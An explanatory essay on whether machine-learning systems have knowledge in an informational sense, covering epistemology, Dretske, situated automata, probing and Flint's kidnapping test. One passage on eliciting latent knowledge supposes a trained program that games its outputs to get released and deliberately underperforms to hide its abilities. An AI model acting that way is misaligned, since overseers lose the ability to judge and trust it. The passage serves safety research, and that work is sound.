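# Do machine-learning systems have knowledge? The informational sense, tested on particular systems

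## The question and the four conditions used to test it

In machine learning, engineers don't write out the rules a program follows, but give it examples and a procedure for adjusting itself until its outputs fit them. People who build and study such programs often say that the programs "know" things. A chess player says that a chess network, a program that has learned to evaluate positions, knows that Black's pawn structure is weak. A security engineer says that an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, knows a particular employee's face. Almost anyone will say that a chatbot knows that Vienna is the capital of Austria.

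These remarks may be literally true, or they may be loose talk, like saying that a car doesn't want to start without believing that it has wants. Which they are depends partly on what knowledge requires and partly on what goes on inside the system. The word "knowledge" may also cover more than one state. A program could have knowledge in a minimal, informational sense, in that it has information about the world and can use it reliably to guide action, and still lack the fuller standing that people grant each other as knowers.

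The minimal sense of knowledge matters in practice to AI safety researchers, who want to find out what a system knows without relying on its answers. Training shapes both the answers and the information behind them, and the answers may not match that information.

### Facts and skills

Philosophers distinguish knowing-that, the knowledge of a fact, from knowing-how, the knowledge a swimmer or a pianist has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, introductory courses usually add acquaintance, the sense in which one knows one's mother. The engineer's "knows a face" sounds like acquaintance, but we can check only a fact, that this picture shows that employee. The chess network has some skill, and the remark about pawns implies that it also knows a fact.

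Philosophers have long disputed whether skill reduces to knowledge of facts. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that it does not. He pointed out that considering a proposition is itself something one can do intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act had to begin with considering a proposition, that act would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin. He also observed that telling a stupid player a set of truths, whatever they were, would not make him a clever one. His opponents, the intellectualists, hold that knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The obvious counterexample is a learner whose instructor points at a swimmer and says, truly, that the learner could swim that way too. The learner now knows the fact but might still be unable to swim. Intellectualists often reply that the learner grasps the fact as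 an observer would and not as a swimmer would. Carlotta Pavese has proposed modelling the practical kind of grasp on computer programs, which break a task into the smallest operations that a system can execute. Critics find this notion of practical grasp obscure.

Testing a chess network doesn't require settling that dispute, but the dispute is a reason for caution. Strong play establishes that the network has skill, and a further argument is needed to show that it has the fact about the pawns.

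### Justified true belief

For knowledge of facts, the usual starting point is an analysis in three parts. A person S knows that p if and only if

1. p is true,
2. S believes that p, and
3. S is justified in believing that p.

The third clause keeps out lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published an article that persuaded almost all epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) that the three clauses are not enough. In his first case, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that whoever gets the job has ten coins in their pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he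 also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but that evidence has nothing to do with what makes the belief true.

Philosophers spent the following decades adding conditions to close the gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), no analysis has won wide acceptance, and some epistemologists doubt that knowledge can be analyzed. In 1994, Linda Zagzebski gave a general reason why these attempts fail. If an extra condition does not itself guarantee truth, a justified belief can meet it and still be false. The case can then be changed so that the belief is true by luck, and the belief will again seem to fall short of knowledge.

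The belief clause is already a problem for machines, because it is unclear what it would mean for an image classifier to believe anything, let alone with justification. Even for people, philosophers dispute whether knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford imagined a man, Albert, who takes a quiz on English history, thinks he is guessing, and gets most of it right, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. His critics reply either that Albert tacitly believes it or that he doesn't know it.

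Some epistemologists, including John Hawthorne, also recognise an undemanding use of "know" that requires only true belief. A teacher counting the students who know that Vienna is the capital of Austria counts those who answer "Vienna", without asking why they believe it. Others would say that this uses "know" loosely. A chatbot would pass the teacher's test, but so would a card reading "Vienna" held up at the right moment, so a test for knowledge must require more than right answers.

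### Reliability in place of justification

In 1979, Alvin Goldman proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on how it was formed. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, summarize the central idea as the claim that beliefs are justified when they come from a process that can be relied on to produce true ones, and only then. Perception, memory and good reasoning qualify, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. Goldman left vague what share of the beliefs a process produces must be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the share must be well above half but need not be 100%.

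Reliabilists about knowledge replace the justification condition with a requirement that the belief come from a reliable process. The subject doesn't need to have reasons for the belief, which makes it easier to count animals, and perhaps machines, as knowers. David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer. Fred Dretske, who based his theory of knowledge on information, wanted to allow that a frog or a dog could know things.

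The objections to reliabilism apply to machines almost unchanged. In 1980 Laurence BonJour described Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. One day, through this power alone, Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour judges that this belief is unjustified, and anyone who agrees will probably deny that a good record is enough to give a face classifier knowledge. Goldman later replied that people judge such cases by mental lists of methods they have found trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that clairvoyance resembles the untrustworthy ones. If he is right, people's first reactions to an unfamiliar mechanism are weak evidence about it, because they depend on what the mechanism resembles rather than on how often it is right.

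Identifying the process at issue is harder. Conee and Feldman describe a man who looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. They ask whether the relevant process is perception, vision, or the visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, since each may succeed at a different rate. They call this the generality problem. A chatbot's answer about Vienna likewise belongs to several classes (answers to questions, answers about capitals, answers in English about European capitals), and the program may perform very differently on each.

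Whether someone knows something also depends on their surroundings. In a 1976 example from Goldman, Henry drives through a district full of barn façades and happens to look at a real barn. His eyesight is generally reliable, but it could easily mislead him about barns in this district, and almost all epistemologists deny that he knows he is looking at one. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reliabilism distinguishes global reliability, over all or many uses of a method, from local reliability, in scenarios linked to the one at hand. Henry's eyesight is globally reliable, but it isn't locally reliable for identifying barns in this district.

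### Four conditions for informational knowledge

L. A. Paul, a philosopher who writes on what language models know (these are the programs behind chatbots, and they produce text by predicting the next word), quotes a formula from Robert Stalnaker that mentions neither belief nor justification. To have knowledge, on this formula, is to possess information and to be able to use it to guide action. The idea is close to the "instrumental knowledge", defined by a set of abilities, that Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant to language models. Together with the reliabilist's demand, Stalnaker's formula yields four conditions. A system knows something in the informational sense if

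1. it carries the information, so that some inner state of the system varies with the fact in question;
2. it can use the information, in that its own later operations can extract it;
3. the information guides what the system does, so that a different inner state would have led to different behaviour;
4. it meets the first three conditions reliably over the relevant range of situations.

The third condition is slightly stricter than the formula, which requires only an ability. An ability that a system never uses doesn't show in its behaviour, so an observer would struggle to tell the system from a mere store of data. The card that reads "Vienna" fails the second and third conditions because it does nothing with the word. A program that names capitals at random and is right once fails the first and fourth.

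This is a working test rather than a definition philosophers have agreed on, and Zagzebski's recipe for counterexamples would probably defeat it as a definition. For example, a door sensor that has been accurate for years might stick at "open" just as somebody opens the door, so that the warning lamp is correct by luck. The conditions also come in degrees, so a system will often meet one to some extent, whereas Ryle held that we never speak of partial knowledge of a fact. The words "relevant range" reintroduce the generality problem, so whoever applies the test has to state the range for each system, preferably before looking at the results.

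### Measuring what a state carries

The first condition has an exact measure, mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It is the amount by which learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about the state of another, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about a quantity $X$, its entropy, is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

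and the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is that entropy minus what remains of it, on average, once one knows $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Suppose a door is equally likely to be open or shut, and a sensor reads its state correctly 90% of the time in either case. Before the reading, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterward, the indicated state has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits. The sensor therefore carries about 0.53 bits about the door, only a little over half of the original uncertainty.

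A sensor that is wrong 90% of the time carries the same 0.53 bits, because anyone who knows about the fault can reverse the reading. The figure also depends on how common each state is. If the door is open 99% of the time, the original sensor carries only about 0.025 bits, and a person who always guesses "open" will be right more often than the sensor. A high value doesn't establish that anything can read the state. An encrypted file carries its full contents, but only someone with the key can read them.

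### Looking inside a network

In a door sensor one can point to the part that carries the information. In a neural network one has to search for it. Such a network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result. Training sets the weights, which start at random values. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss function measures how far its output lies from the desired one. Calculus then gives, for each weight $w$, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss $L$, and the training program moves every weight a small step that way:

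$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

with $\eta$ for the size of the step. It repeats this over a very large number of examples, which for a chess network may be positions paired with the result of the game, and for a language model are stretches of text paired with the word that came next. Afterwards the weights usually stay fixed. Activations are the numbers that the units compute while the network handles one input, and the next input brings new ones. So the information that Vienna is the capital of Austria must sit in a language model's weights, unless the user's question supplies it, while information about the pawns now on the board has to show up in a chess network's activations.

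Researchers look for information in a network's activations by training a probe, a small model that predicts one property from them. To probe a chess network for weak pawns, they would run the network on thousands of positions, record the activations of one layer, label each position by whether the pawns are weak, and train the probe on some of the positions. If the probe then labels the rest much better than chance, the activations carry the information in a form that a simple model can extract. However, a powerful probe may work out the answer from activations that are little more than a raw copy of the board, so researchers favour simple probes and compare the result with that for a network with random weights. A probe may fail even when the network has the information, because the probe is too simple or the researchers picked the wrong layer. A probe may also succeed by finding information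 the network never uses, since activations can carry a property as a by-product of computing something else. Probing gives evidence about the first condition and weaker evidence about the second.

The third condition requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They might take a position with sound pawns, shift the activations in the direction that the probe associates with weak ones, and check whether the network rates the position lower and chooses a move that defends the pawns. If it does, and an equally large shift in a random direction has no such effect, then the output depends on the information about pawn weakness or on something closely tied to it. But a large shift may put the network in a state that no real position would produce, in which case its response shows little about ordinary play. A shift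 that has no effect does not prove that the network wasn't using the information, since another part of the network may carry a second copy. The results also cover only the inputs that were tested, so the fourth condition needs separate evidence from tests over many situations, including some unlike the training examples.

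## Thermostats and robot controllers: knowledge as information carried by a state

Engineers build thermostats to respond to temperature, so we don't need a probe to find out what a thermostat responds to. This makes simple machines a good place to ask what it means for a state to carry information, and whether that is enough for knowledge. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that knowledge is a belief caused by the right information. A few years later, the computer scientists Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, who wanted a better way to program robots, defined knowledge for any machine with states, without requiring belief.

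### What a single signal carries

Mutual information is an average over all the readings a device might give. A figure in bits for a car's fuel gauge doesn't tell the driver what the present reading means. Dretske wanted to define the content of one particular signal, such as the fact that there is still petrol in the tank. As Dretske (1983) puts it in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if and only if

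$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{while}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

where $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Suppose a chess player learns that her opponent's knight did not move to a certain square. If she knows that the opponent's own pieces occupy all but one of the other squares it could have reached, the message also carries the information where the knight is. A spectator who lacks that knowledge learns only where the knight is not.

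The probabilities must rest on a lawful connection. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in, because it would not read 72°F if that room were at a different temperature. It carries no information about a neighbour's room that happens to be at the same temperature.

Dretske requires a probability of exactly 1, partly because a lower threshold would let information be lost when it is combined or copied. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal might make it 91% probable that a door is shut and 91% probable that a window is shut. If the two are independent, the probability that both are shut is only about 83%, so the signal would carry each piece of information but not the two together. Similarly, if a note makes it 91% probable that a gauge read "full", and that reading makes it 91% probable that the tank was full, the note may leave the probability of a full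 tank below 90%, although each link met the threshold. This would violate what Dretske calls the xerox principle, that a copy of a copy must carry what the original carried. He also argues that no lower threshold fits what people mean by knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, and it is hard to see why a few more red balls would change that.

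Information is therefore always true. Dretske remarks that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

A sceptic will reply that nothing ever has a probability of 1, since the spring in a voltmeter could weaken or a prankster could interfere with the wires. Dretske answers that engineers who call a voltmeter noiseless hold such things fixed, and that without some fixed background nobody could compute how much information any signal carries. He calls this background the channel conditions and gives departures from it a probability of zero. Similarly, people call a refrigerator empty without counting the air molecules in it. He concedes that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. This choice has large effects, since a generous list of channel conditions can make a poor instrument count as a perfect one. The "relevant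 range" in the four conditions plays the same role and has the same weakness.

### Why Dretske asks for a belief as well

Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused or sustained by information, and he limits the analysis to what people learn by perceiving things. Suppose you and a friend have agreed on a signal of three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If that pattern makes you believe that your friend has arrived, you know it. If any knock would have convinced you, and someone else might have been at the door, you don't know it, even though your friend is there. The knocks also rattle the windows, but any knocking that loud would rattle them, so the information isn't the cause of the rattling.

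The definition does not require reasons or justification. It also blocks the argument in Gettier's first case, where Smith reasons from the false claim that Jones will get the job. Smith can have good evidence for that claim, but he cannot have the information that Jones will get the job, because it is false.

Dretske's account of belief starts from how a system codes the information it receives. A photograph of an apple carries the information that it is an apple together with its colour, size and surroundings, which he calls analog coding. The sentence "that is an apple" carries only the information that it is an apple, which is digital coding. Someone who glances into a crowded room may see 28 people without forming a belief about the number, because her visual experience contains the information that there are 28 but she hasn't extracted it. Dretske applies the same point to computers.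 To recognise the letter A, a program has to discard the size, orientation and colour of each example and produce one type of inner state for all of them, so a computer that only passed its input along would recognise nothing.

This coding is still not enough for belief, because beliefs can be false. Dretske explains false belief by saying that learning gives some inner structures the function of carrying a certain kind of information. A child who has learned to pick out birds has a structure whose function is to indicate birds, and when an aeroplane triggers it, the child falsely believes that there is a bird.

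### Knowledge without belief

In the mid-1980s, artificial intelligence researchers usually said a machine knew a fact if it stored a sentence expressing that fact or could derive one from other stored sentences. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, called this a very limited conception. His alternative, situated-automata theory, defines a machine's knowledge by how its states correlate with its surroundings. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, showed that this definition satisfies the standard laws of the logic of knowledge without requiring the machine to store formulas.

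The definition starts from a set $W$ of possible histories of the machine and its environment, leaving out those that break the laws of nature or the constraints of the design. Let $w(a,t)$ be the value in part $a$ of the machine at time $t$ in history $w$. Then

$$K(a,p) \text{ holds at } (w,t) \iff p \text{ holds at every } (w',t') \text{ with } w'(a,t') = w(a,t).$$

In words, a part of the machine knows $p$ if $p$ is true at every possible moment at which that part has its present value. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) uses essentially the same definition for systems of several communicating processes, where each process knows whatever is true in every global state in which it has its present local state. Truth at every compatible moment corresponds to Dretske's probability of 1, and the choice of $W$ corresponds to his channel conditions, but the definition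 has no counterpart to his requirement of belief.

A small robot shows how the definition works. It drives around a room, and at each tick of its clock a bumper signal $b$ is 1 if the robot is touching something and 0 if it is not. One bit of memory, $m$, starts at 0 and follows the rule

$$m \leftarrow m \text{ or } b,$$

so it turns to 1 one tick after the first contact and stays there. To find out what the robot knows when $m = 1$, collect every moment in every permitted history at which $m$ is 1. In some of these histories the robot hit a wall one tick earlier, and in others it hit a chair leg an hour earlier. It has touched something in all of them, so it knows that. It doesn't know when, or what it hit. With the bumper and the memory bit together there are four cases.

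| Bumper | Memory | What the robot knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | It is touching nothing and has touched nothing since it started. |
| 1 | 0 | It is touching something for the first time. |
| 0 | 1 | It is touching nothing now but has touched something before. |
| 1 | 1 | It is touching something now and was also touching something at an earlier tick. |

The two bits together carry the information that this is the first contact, though neither does alone. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, call the general rule spatial monotonicity. If one part carries $p$ and another carries $q$, the two together carry "$p$ and $q$". Engineers can therefore build the parts separately and combine them safely.

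The robot's knowledge also depends on things outside the bit. If the designer can guarantee a room without furniture, that rules out the histories in which the robot touches a chair leg, and the same value $m = 1$ carries the information that the robot has touched a wall. If the programmer makes the robot switch its motors off permanently on the first contact, $m = 1$ also carries the information that the motors are off.

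A different memory rule makes the robot forget. If $m$ copies only the bumper signal of the previous tick, a robot that hit a wall five ticks ago can be in the same state as one that has never hit anything, so it no longer knows about the collision. Fagin and his coauthors point out that an agent that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory, so forgetting is normal for real machines.

### Always true, and closed under logic

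Knowledge in this sense cannot be false. The actual moment is one of the moments that the definition compares, so whatever holds at all of them holds now. It is also closed under logical consequence. If $p$ is true at every compatible moment, and so is "if $p$ then $q$", then $q$ is true at all of them too:

$$K(a, p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow (K(a,p) \rightarrow K(a,q)).$$

A machine's state can carry information without any part of the machine inferring it. Rosenschein and Kaelbling give the example of a memory location that holds a lower bound on Fred's age. If the designers assume that 18-year-olds can vote, then any value of 18 or more carries the information that Fred can vote. Their program RULER worked out such consequences in advance from a written description of the environment and turned them into a circuit that updated itself in a fixed time. The circuit contained no sentence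 about voting. Infinitely many facts may follow from one stored value, and the machine "knows" them all without extra computation.

Human knowledge is not closed in this way. Oliveira, in *Externalism About Knowledge*, notes that someone can seem to know that they won't be able to pay off their mortgage next month without knowing that they won't win the lottery, although winning would let them pay it off. Closure also creates a more practical problem for machines. Suppose a register holds the number 3,127. Whenever it holds that number, it holds the product of 53 and 59, so in this sense the machine knows the factors of its own number even if none of its circuits can factor anything. Fagin and colleagues accept this consequence. They call the notion external, meaning that designers use it to reason about a system, and state that a process cannot answer questions based on such knowledge.

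The definition is an exact, all-or-nothing version of the first of the four conditions, that the system carries the information. A system can meet it without being able to use the information. Rosenschein and Kaelbling treat use as a separate engineering problem, in which a circuit has to translate the information one part carries into a form another part can use. A finite machine can always do this in principle, but in the worst case the number of logic gates grows exponentially. The definition also doesn't require the information to guide anything. If somebody disconnects the memory bit from the motors, the robot's first collision no longer affects its behaviour, but by the definition the robot still knows about it.

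### The thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that a thermostat has beliefs. The thermostat in his example turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He did not ascribe to it any opinion about the weather, whether the heat is on, or its own beliefs.

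McCarthy admitted that he was partly being provocative, but he also had a general argument. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate, he proposed, when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us predict or repair the machine. The beliefs should be consistent, change sensibly with what the machine observes, and explain its behaviour as the pursuit of its goals. He preferred the smallest set of beliefs that would do this, so he would ascribe none to a stone, which neither changes nor behaves. Ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat helps only a little, since anyone can understand the mechanism without them. It helps more with thermostats in general, because they measure temperature in many ways and the same three beliefs fit them all. When the upstairs of his own house overheated, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat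 mistakenly believed that it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve.

The definition by correlation gives a slightly different result. In a thermostat set to 20°C, the switch that controls the heat goes on below 19°C and stays on until the room passes 21°C. The "on" position therefore carries the information that the room is no warmer than 21°C, and "off" that it is no colder than 19°C. Neither position carries the information that the room is too cold, or that it is OK. To find states that match McCarthy's three beliefs, one has to look beyond the switch and include the part that measures the temperature, such as a metal strip that bends as it warms. Under this definition, the thermostat also knows what it knows, which McCarthy declined to attribute to it. Whether $p$ holds at all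 moments with a given inner value depends only on that value, so a machine that knows $p$ also knows that it knows $p$.

Dretske would not have called this knowledge, because for him knowledge requires belief. He granted that voltmeters, thermometers and radios have states with content, but thought we differ from them in how we process, encode and use the information. The lack of digital coding is a weak reason for excluding a thermostat, since its switch does discard detail about how far below 19°C the room is. Dretske's remarks on when it is worth treating information as a cause suggest a better reason. The many different sights a child calls "bird" may share only the information that there is a bird. But everything that makes a thermostat switch shares a simple physical property, the temperature of the strip, which completely explains the switching. A thermostat also hasn't learned anything,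 because its makers assigned its states their job, much as a mapmaker decides that blue ink means water. This reason is weaker, since Dretske allowed that some concepts might be innate.

McCarthy and Dretske disagree about whether the thermostat has a belief, but informational knowledge doesn't require one. An ordinary thermostat meets the four conditions for knowing roughly how warm it is where it hangs. The strip carries the information, the switch can use it, the information controls the heat, and all this works reliably in normal indoor conditions. If the claim is about the whole room, those conditions have to exclude a lamp placed right beside the thermostat. McCarthy also considered a thermostat whose wires to the furnace somebody has cut. He wanted to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so helps whoever has to repair it. But it no longer meets the four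 conditions, since the strip and the switch no longer control anything. The word "knows" helps the repairer identify the part that still works, but "still registers the temperature" would do that just as well.

### Sensors that are sometimes wrong

Neither strict definition allows for the errors that ordinary sensors make. When the door sensor that is right 90% of the time reads "open", it does not carry the information that the door is open under Dretske's definition or Rosenschein's, because it sometimes reads "open" when the door is shut.

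There are two ways to soften this without giving up the definitions. One is to weaken the content. A thermometer that reads 20°C with an error of up to one degree carries the information that the room is between 19°C and 21°C, but not that it is exactly 20°C. A sensor with only two readings offers no similar weaker content. The other way is to count the causes of error as violations of the channel conditions, which is reasonable for a rare fault but not for something that goes wrong one time in ten in normal use. Patrick Suppes (1983), in *Probability and information*, a published comment on Dretske's book, objected to the whole strategy. He pointed out that since the eighteenth century scientists have had a theory of errors whose causes nobody can identify and remove. In his view, a sound account of observation has to accept that such errors will persist and treat them probabilistically.

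Rosenschein and Michal Irani later extended situated-automata theory to probabilities, and found that information from different parts of a machine could no longer be combined safely. Suppose that 95% of a robot's collisions are with walls, so that a bumper signal makes a wall 95% probable. If a heat sensor then shows that the obstacle is as warm as a human body, a wall becomes very improbable. In the strict theory, a second reading could never undo the information carried by the first. To address this problem, Rosenschein and Irani had the designer state limits on certain probabilities given partial information about the machine's state. Engineers can build machines this way, but the method relies more heavily on the designer's assumptions.

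The four conditions require reliability rather than certainty, so a useful but imperfect sensor can meet them. Dretske foresaw the drawback, which is that small chances of error add up across many facts. If a machine is right about each of a hundred independent facts 99% of the time, it may know each of them, but it is right about all hundred only about 37% of the time. Anyone who uses the conditions therefore has to test a combined claim separately rather than infer it from its parts.

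### States that cannot be wrong

Suppose the robot's bumper switch sticks at 1 in the middle of an empty room. We would naturally say that the robot wrongly registers a collision, but the theory allows no state that represents a collision falsely. If the permitted histories include such faults, then $b = 1$ never carried the information that the robot was touching something, and if they don't, the theory doesn't cover this situation. This may be acceptable in an account of knowledge, since nobody can know a falsehood. It is a more serious defect if the account is also supposed to explain what a machine's states are about, because a representation must be able to be wrong.

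Dretske replies by separating the job of a type of state from what each instance of it does. Blue ink on a map means water even where the mapmaker has put it by mistake. Rosenschein and Kaelbling similarly distinguish what a designer intends a value to mean from what it actually correlates with, and prove that the two agree if the inputs and the description of the environment are correct. A stuck switch violates that condition, and the error is the gap between the intended meaning and the actual state of the room. This answer works well for the robot, which has a designer to consult. It helps much less with a trained network, where nobody assigned a meaning to the individual units, so the explanation of error has to rely on Dretske's appeal to learning.

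### Stones and footprints

The remaining worry is that almost everything counts as knowing something. Dretske's examples of things that carry information include tracks in the snow and light from a distant star. By the definition from epistemic logic, snow with fox tracks in it knows that a fox has passed, as long as nothing else could have made them. Even a featureless stone counts as knowing every truth of logic, because these truths hold at all possible moments.

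As an account of knowledge, the definition includes far too much, though this does no harm for the purpose of Fagin and his coauthors, since a designer who reasons about communicating processes has no reason to ask about snow. Dretske avoids the problem by requiring belief, and McCarthy by ascribing beliefs only where they help to explain behaviour. McCarthy notes that complexity is not what matters, since a car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to say what a car would believe. The four conditions exclude the snow for a similar reason, because nothing in the snow reads the tracks and the snow would lie there in the same way without them.

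The informational sense of knowledge does not exclude the thermostat. L. A. Paul does exclude it, and many readers will feel that a definition of knowledge that includes a thermostat has already failed. But by this test the thermostat has very little knowledge. It has information about one quantity at one place and can do one thing with it. McCarthy went further and ascribed beliefs to it, but he still saw no need to say that it understands what "too cold" means.

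## Data recorders and go-karts: why stored information is not enough

A stone or a patch of snow can carry a lot of information, so a definition of knowledge that requires only information implies that they know things. Alex Flint (2021) looked for a stricter but still purely physical definition in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a sequence of six posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish. He considered four candidates and found a counterexample to each.

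Flint wanted to define knowledge in order to inspect trained programs. Machine learning finds a program by automated search, and its engineers may have little idea how the result works inside. Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has unexpectedly acquired sophisticated knowledge of human psychology. He might choose to switch it off. He would worry less if it had only recorded videos of people, even if the videos contained all the data needed to work out the same psychology. The machine's behaviour may not reveal whether it has the knowledge or only the recordings, because a program that had learned how its own training works could produce whatever outputs would get it released. Offering it bets wouldn't help either, since it might accept losses now to look less capable than it is. An inspector would therefore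 need to apply the definition to the machine's internals. Later researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

Flint imagined a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Someone points to a region of the container and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asked what would have to be physically true for the claim to be right. The definition could not take "agent" or "computer" as basic terms, or depend on being told where the machines are or how they encode anything. Rosenschein could start from the parts of a machine and a designer's list of possible histories, but Flint allowed himself neither. He didn't require the definition to be easy to apply.

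### Resemblance and mutual information

His first candidate is resemblance. On this view, knowledge accumulates on a sheet of paper in the region if the marks on it match the layout of the container better and better over time. Resemblance can be defined fairly exactly, for example by whether the brightness of a point on a street map helps predict the brightness of the same point on an aerial photograph. But a map of the container could also be a file in a computer's memory, where the pattern of electric charge looks nothing like the container, and a snapshot of the computer at one moment gives no clue to how the map is encoded.

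The second candidate, mutual information, avoids this problem by comparing many runs. Suppose a computer with a camera searches the container for an object and stores its location, and the object is in a different place on each run. Across the runs, the computer's state will vary with the object's location, whatever code the computer uses, and the mutual information between state and location will rise as the computer completes its search.

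The computer's case is a counterexample to measuring knowledge by mutual information. Light from the object hits the case as well as the camera, and a photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond in the case. These changes leave traces of the object's location, so by this measure the case may know as much as the computer inside it. A rock orbiting the Earth would likewise know an enormous amount about human affairs. Mutual information also fails for self-knowledge. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a diagram of its own processor is surely learning something, but the mutual information between a thing and itself always equals its entropy, so drawing the diagram doesn't increase it. One reader suggested measuring the mutual information between part of the computer and the whole, which seems a reasonable fix.

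One reader also objected to the example of the case, pointing out that its traces show up only under extremely precise measurement, whereas the computer's record can still be read with less precise measurement. Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, made a related objection using the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of equal length. Let $A$ and $B$ be random bits, and let $C$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. Someone who learns $C$ but knows nothing about $B$ learns nothing about $A$, so $I(C;A) = 0$. Similarly, we learn nothing about the object from a change in an electron if we don't know what else struck the case.

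This objection is right about a single trace, but weak traces can add up. Suppose ten thousand independent traces each have a 51% chance of correctly indicating which half of the container the object is in. A majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. Real noise is unlikely to hide the object as perfectly as a one-time pad would, so the case probably carries information about it in a form that nothing in the container can read.

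### Recorders and models

Flint's third candidate definition uses a coarse description of the system, which he calls a digital abstraction layer. It groups the system's physical states so that the present group is enough to predict the next one. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in countless ways, but anyone who knows which cells are "high" and which are "low" can work out the computer's next step from that alone. DNA has a similar layer, with one of four bases, or two bits, at each position. Most groupings don't allow such predictions. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule, knowing whether each row has an odd or even number of live cells isn't enough to predict the same fact about the next step.

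On this definition, knowledge is the mutual information between the high-level states of a region and the physical state of the whole system. The computer's casing therefore has no knowledge, since its stray traces are not part of any high-level state. The computer with the microscope can learn about itself, because the pattern in its memory comes to match its own physical structure.

However, it gives a video recorder more knowledge than a person. The recorder stores every frame, while the person forgets nearly all of them and retains some idea of how the people in them behave. No refinement of the layer will reverse this result, because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. If $X$ is a record, $Y$ is anything in the world and $t$ is any computation performed on the record, then

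$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

A computation can lose information about the world but cannot add any. If the robot vacuum turned its videos into a model of human psychology and then deleted the videos, its mutual information with the household would fall or stay the same. Flint accepted that a recorder has some knowledge, but found it strange to treat every replacement of data with a model as a loss. Dretske's digital coding would also count as a loss, since it works by discarding detail.

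### The kidnapping test

The fourth candidate defines knowledge by its effect on action. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) begins with a computer that scans the sky for a satellite and has enough power to transmit only one message. Before it receives any signals, it is about equally likely to reach the satellite eventually, wherever the satellite is. Once it has gathered observations and settled on an estimate, it will do very well if the estimate is right and badly if it is wrong. Knowledge has made the computer's success depend more on how the world is. The same is true of a newcomer to modern life who learns to use a search engine. She can find food and housing much more easily, but she would do worse than before in a world where search engines give false answers.

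Flint turned this dependence into a test, which he described as "kidnapping" the system.

1. Put the system in one environment and let it run for a while.
2. Move it, in its present state, to a similar environment and measure how well it performs there.
3. Measure how well it would have performed in the second environment if it had been there from the start.
4. Repeat this for many similar environments.

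The more the moved system systematically underperforms, the more knowledge it had accumulated about the place it came from. If performance is a lap time $T$, the measure is the average over the new environments $e$ of

$$T_{\text{moved}}(e) - T_{\text{from the start}}(e).$$

Flint applied the test to three go-karts on a course with a right turn. The first kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of the turn ahead and plans for it. The second drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects its direction slightly and continues. The third drives like the second but also saves data from many sensors to a hard drive. As each kart enters the right turn, somebody freezes the world and replaces the turn with a different one. The lap times below are invented and cover two courses that differ from the original only at that turn.

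| Kart | Left turn, from the start | Left turn, moved there | Hairpin, from the start | Hairpin, moved there | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | 40 s | 46 s | 44 s | 48 s | 5 s |
| Wall-bumping | 60 s | 60 s | 66 s | 66 s | 0 s |
| Wall-bumping with recorder | 60 s | 60 s | 66 s | 66 s | 0 s |

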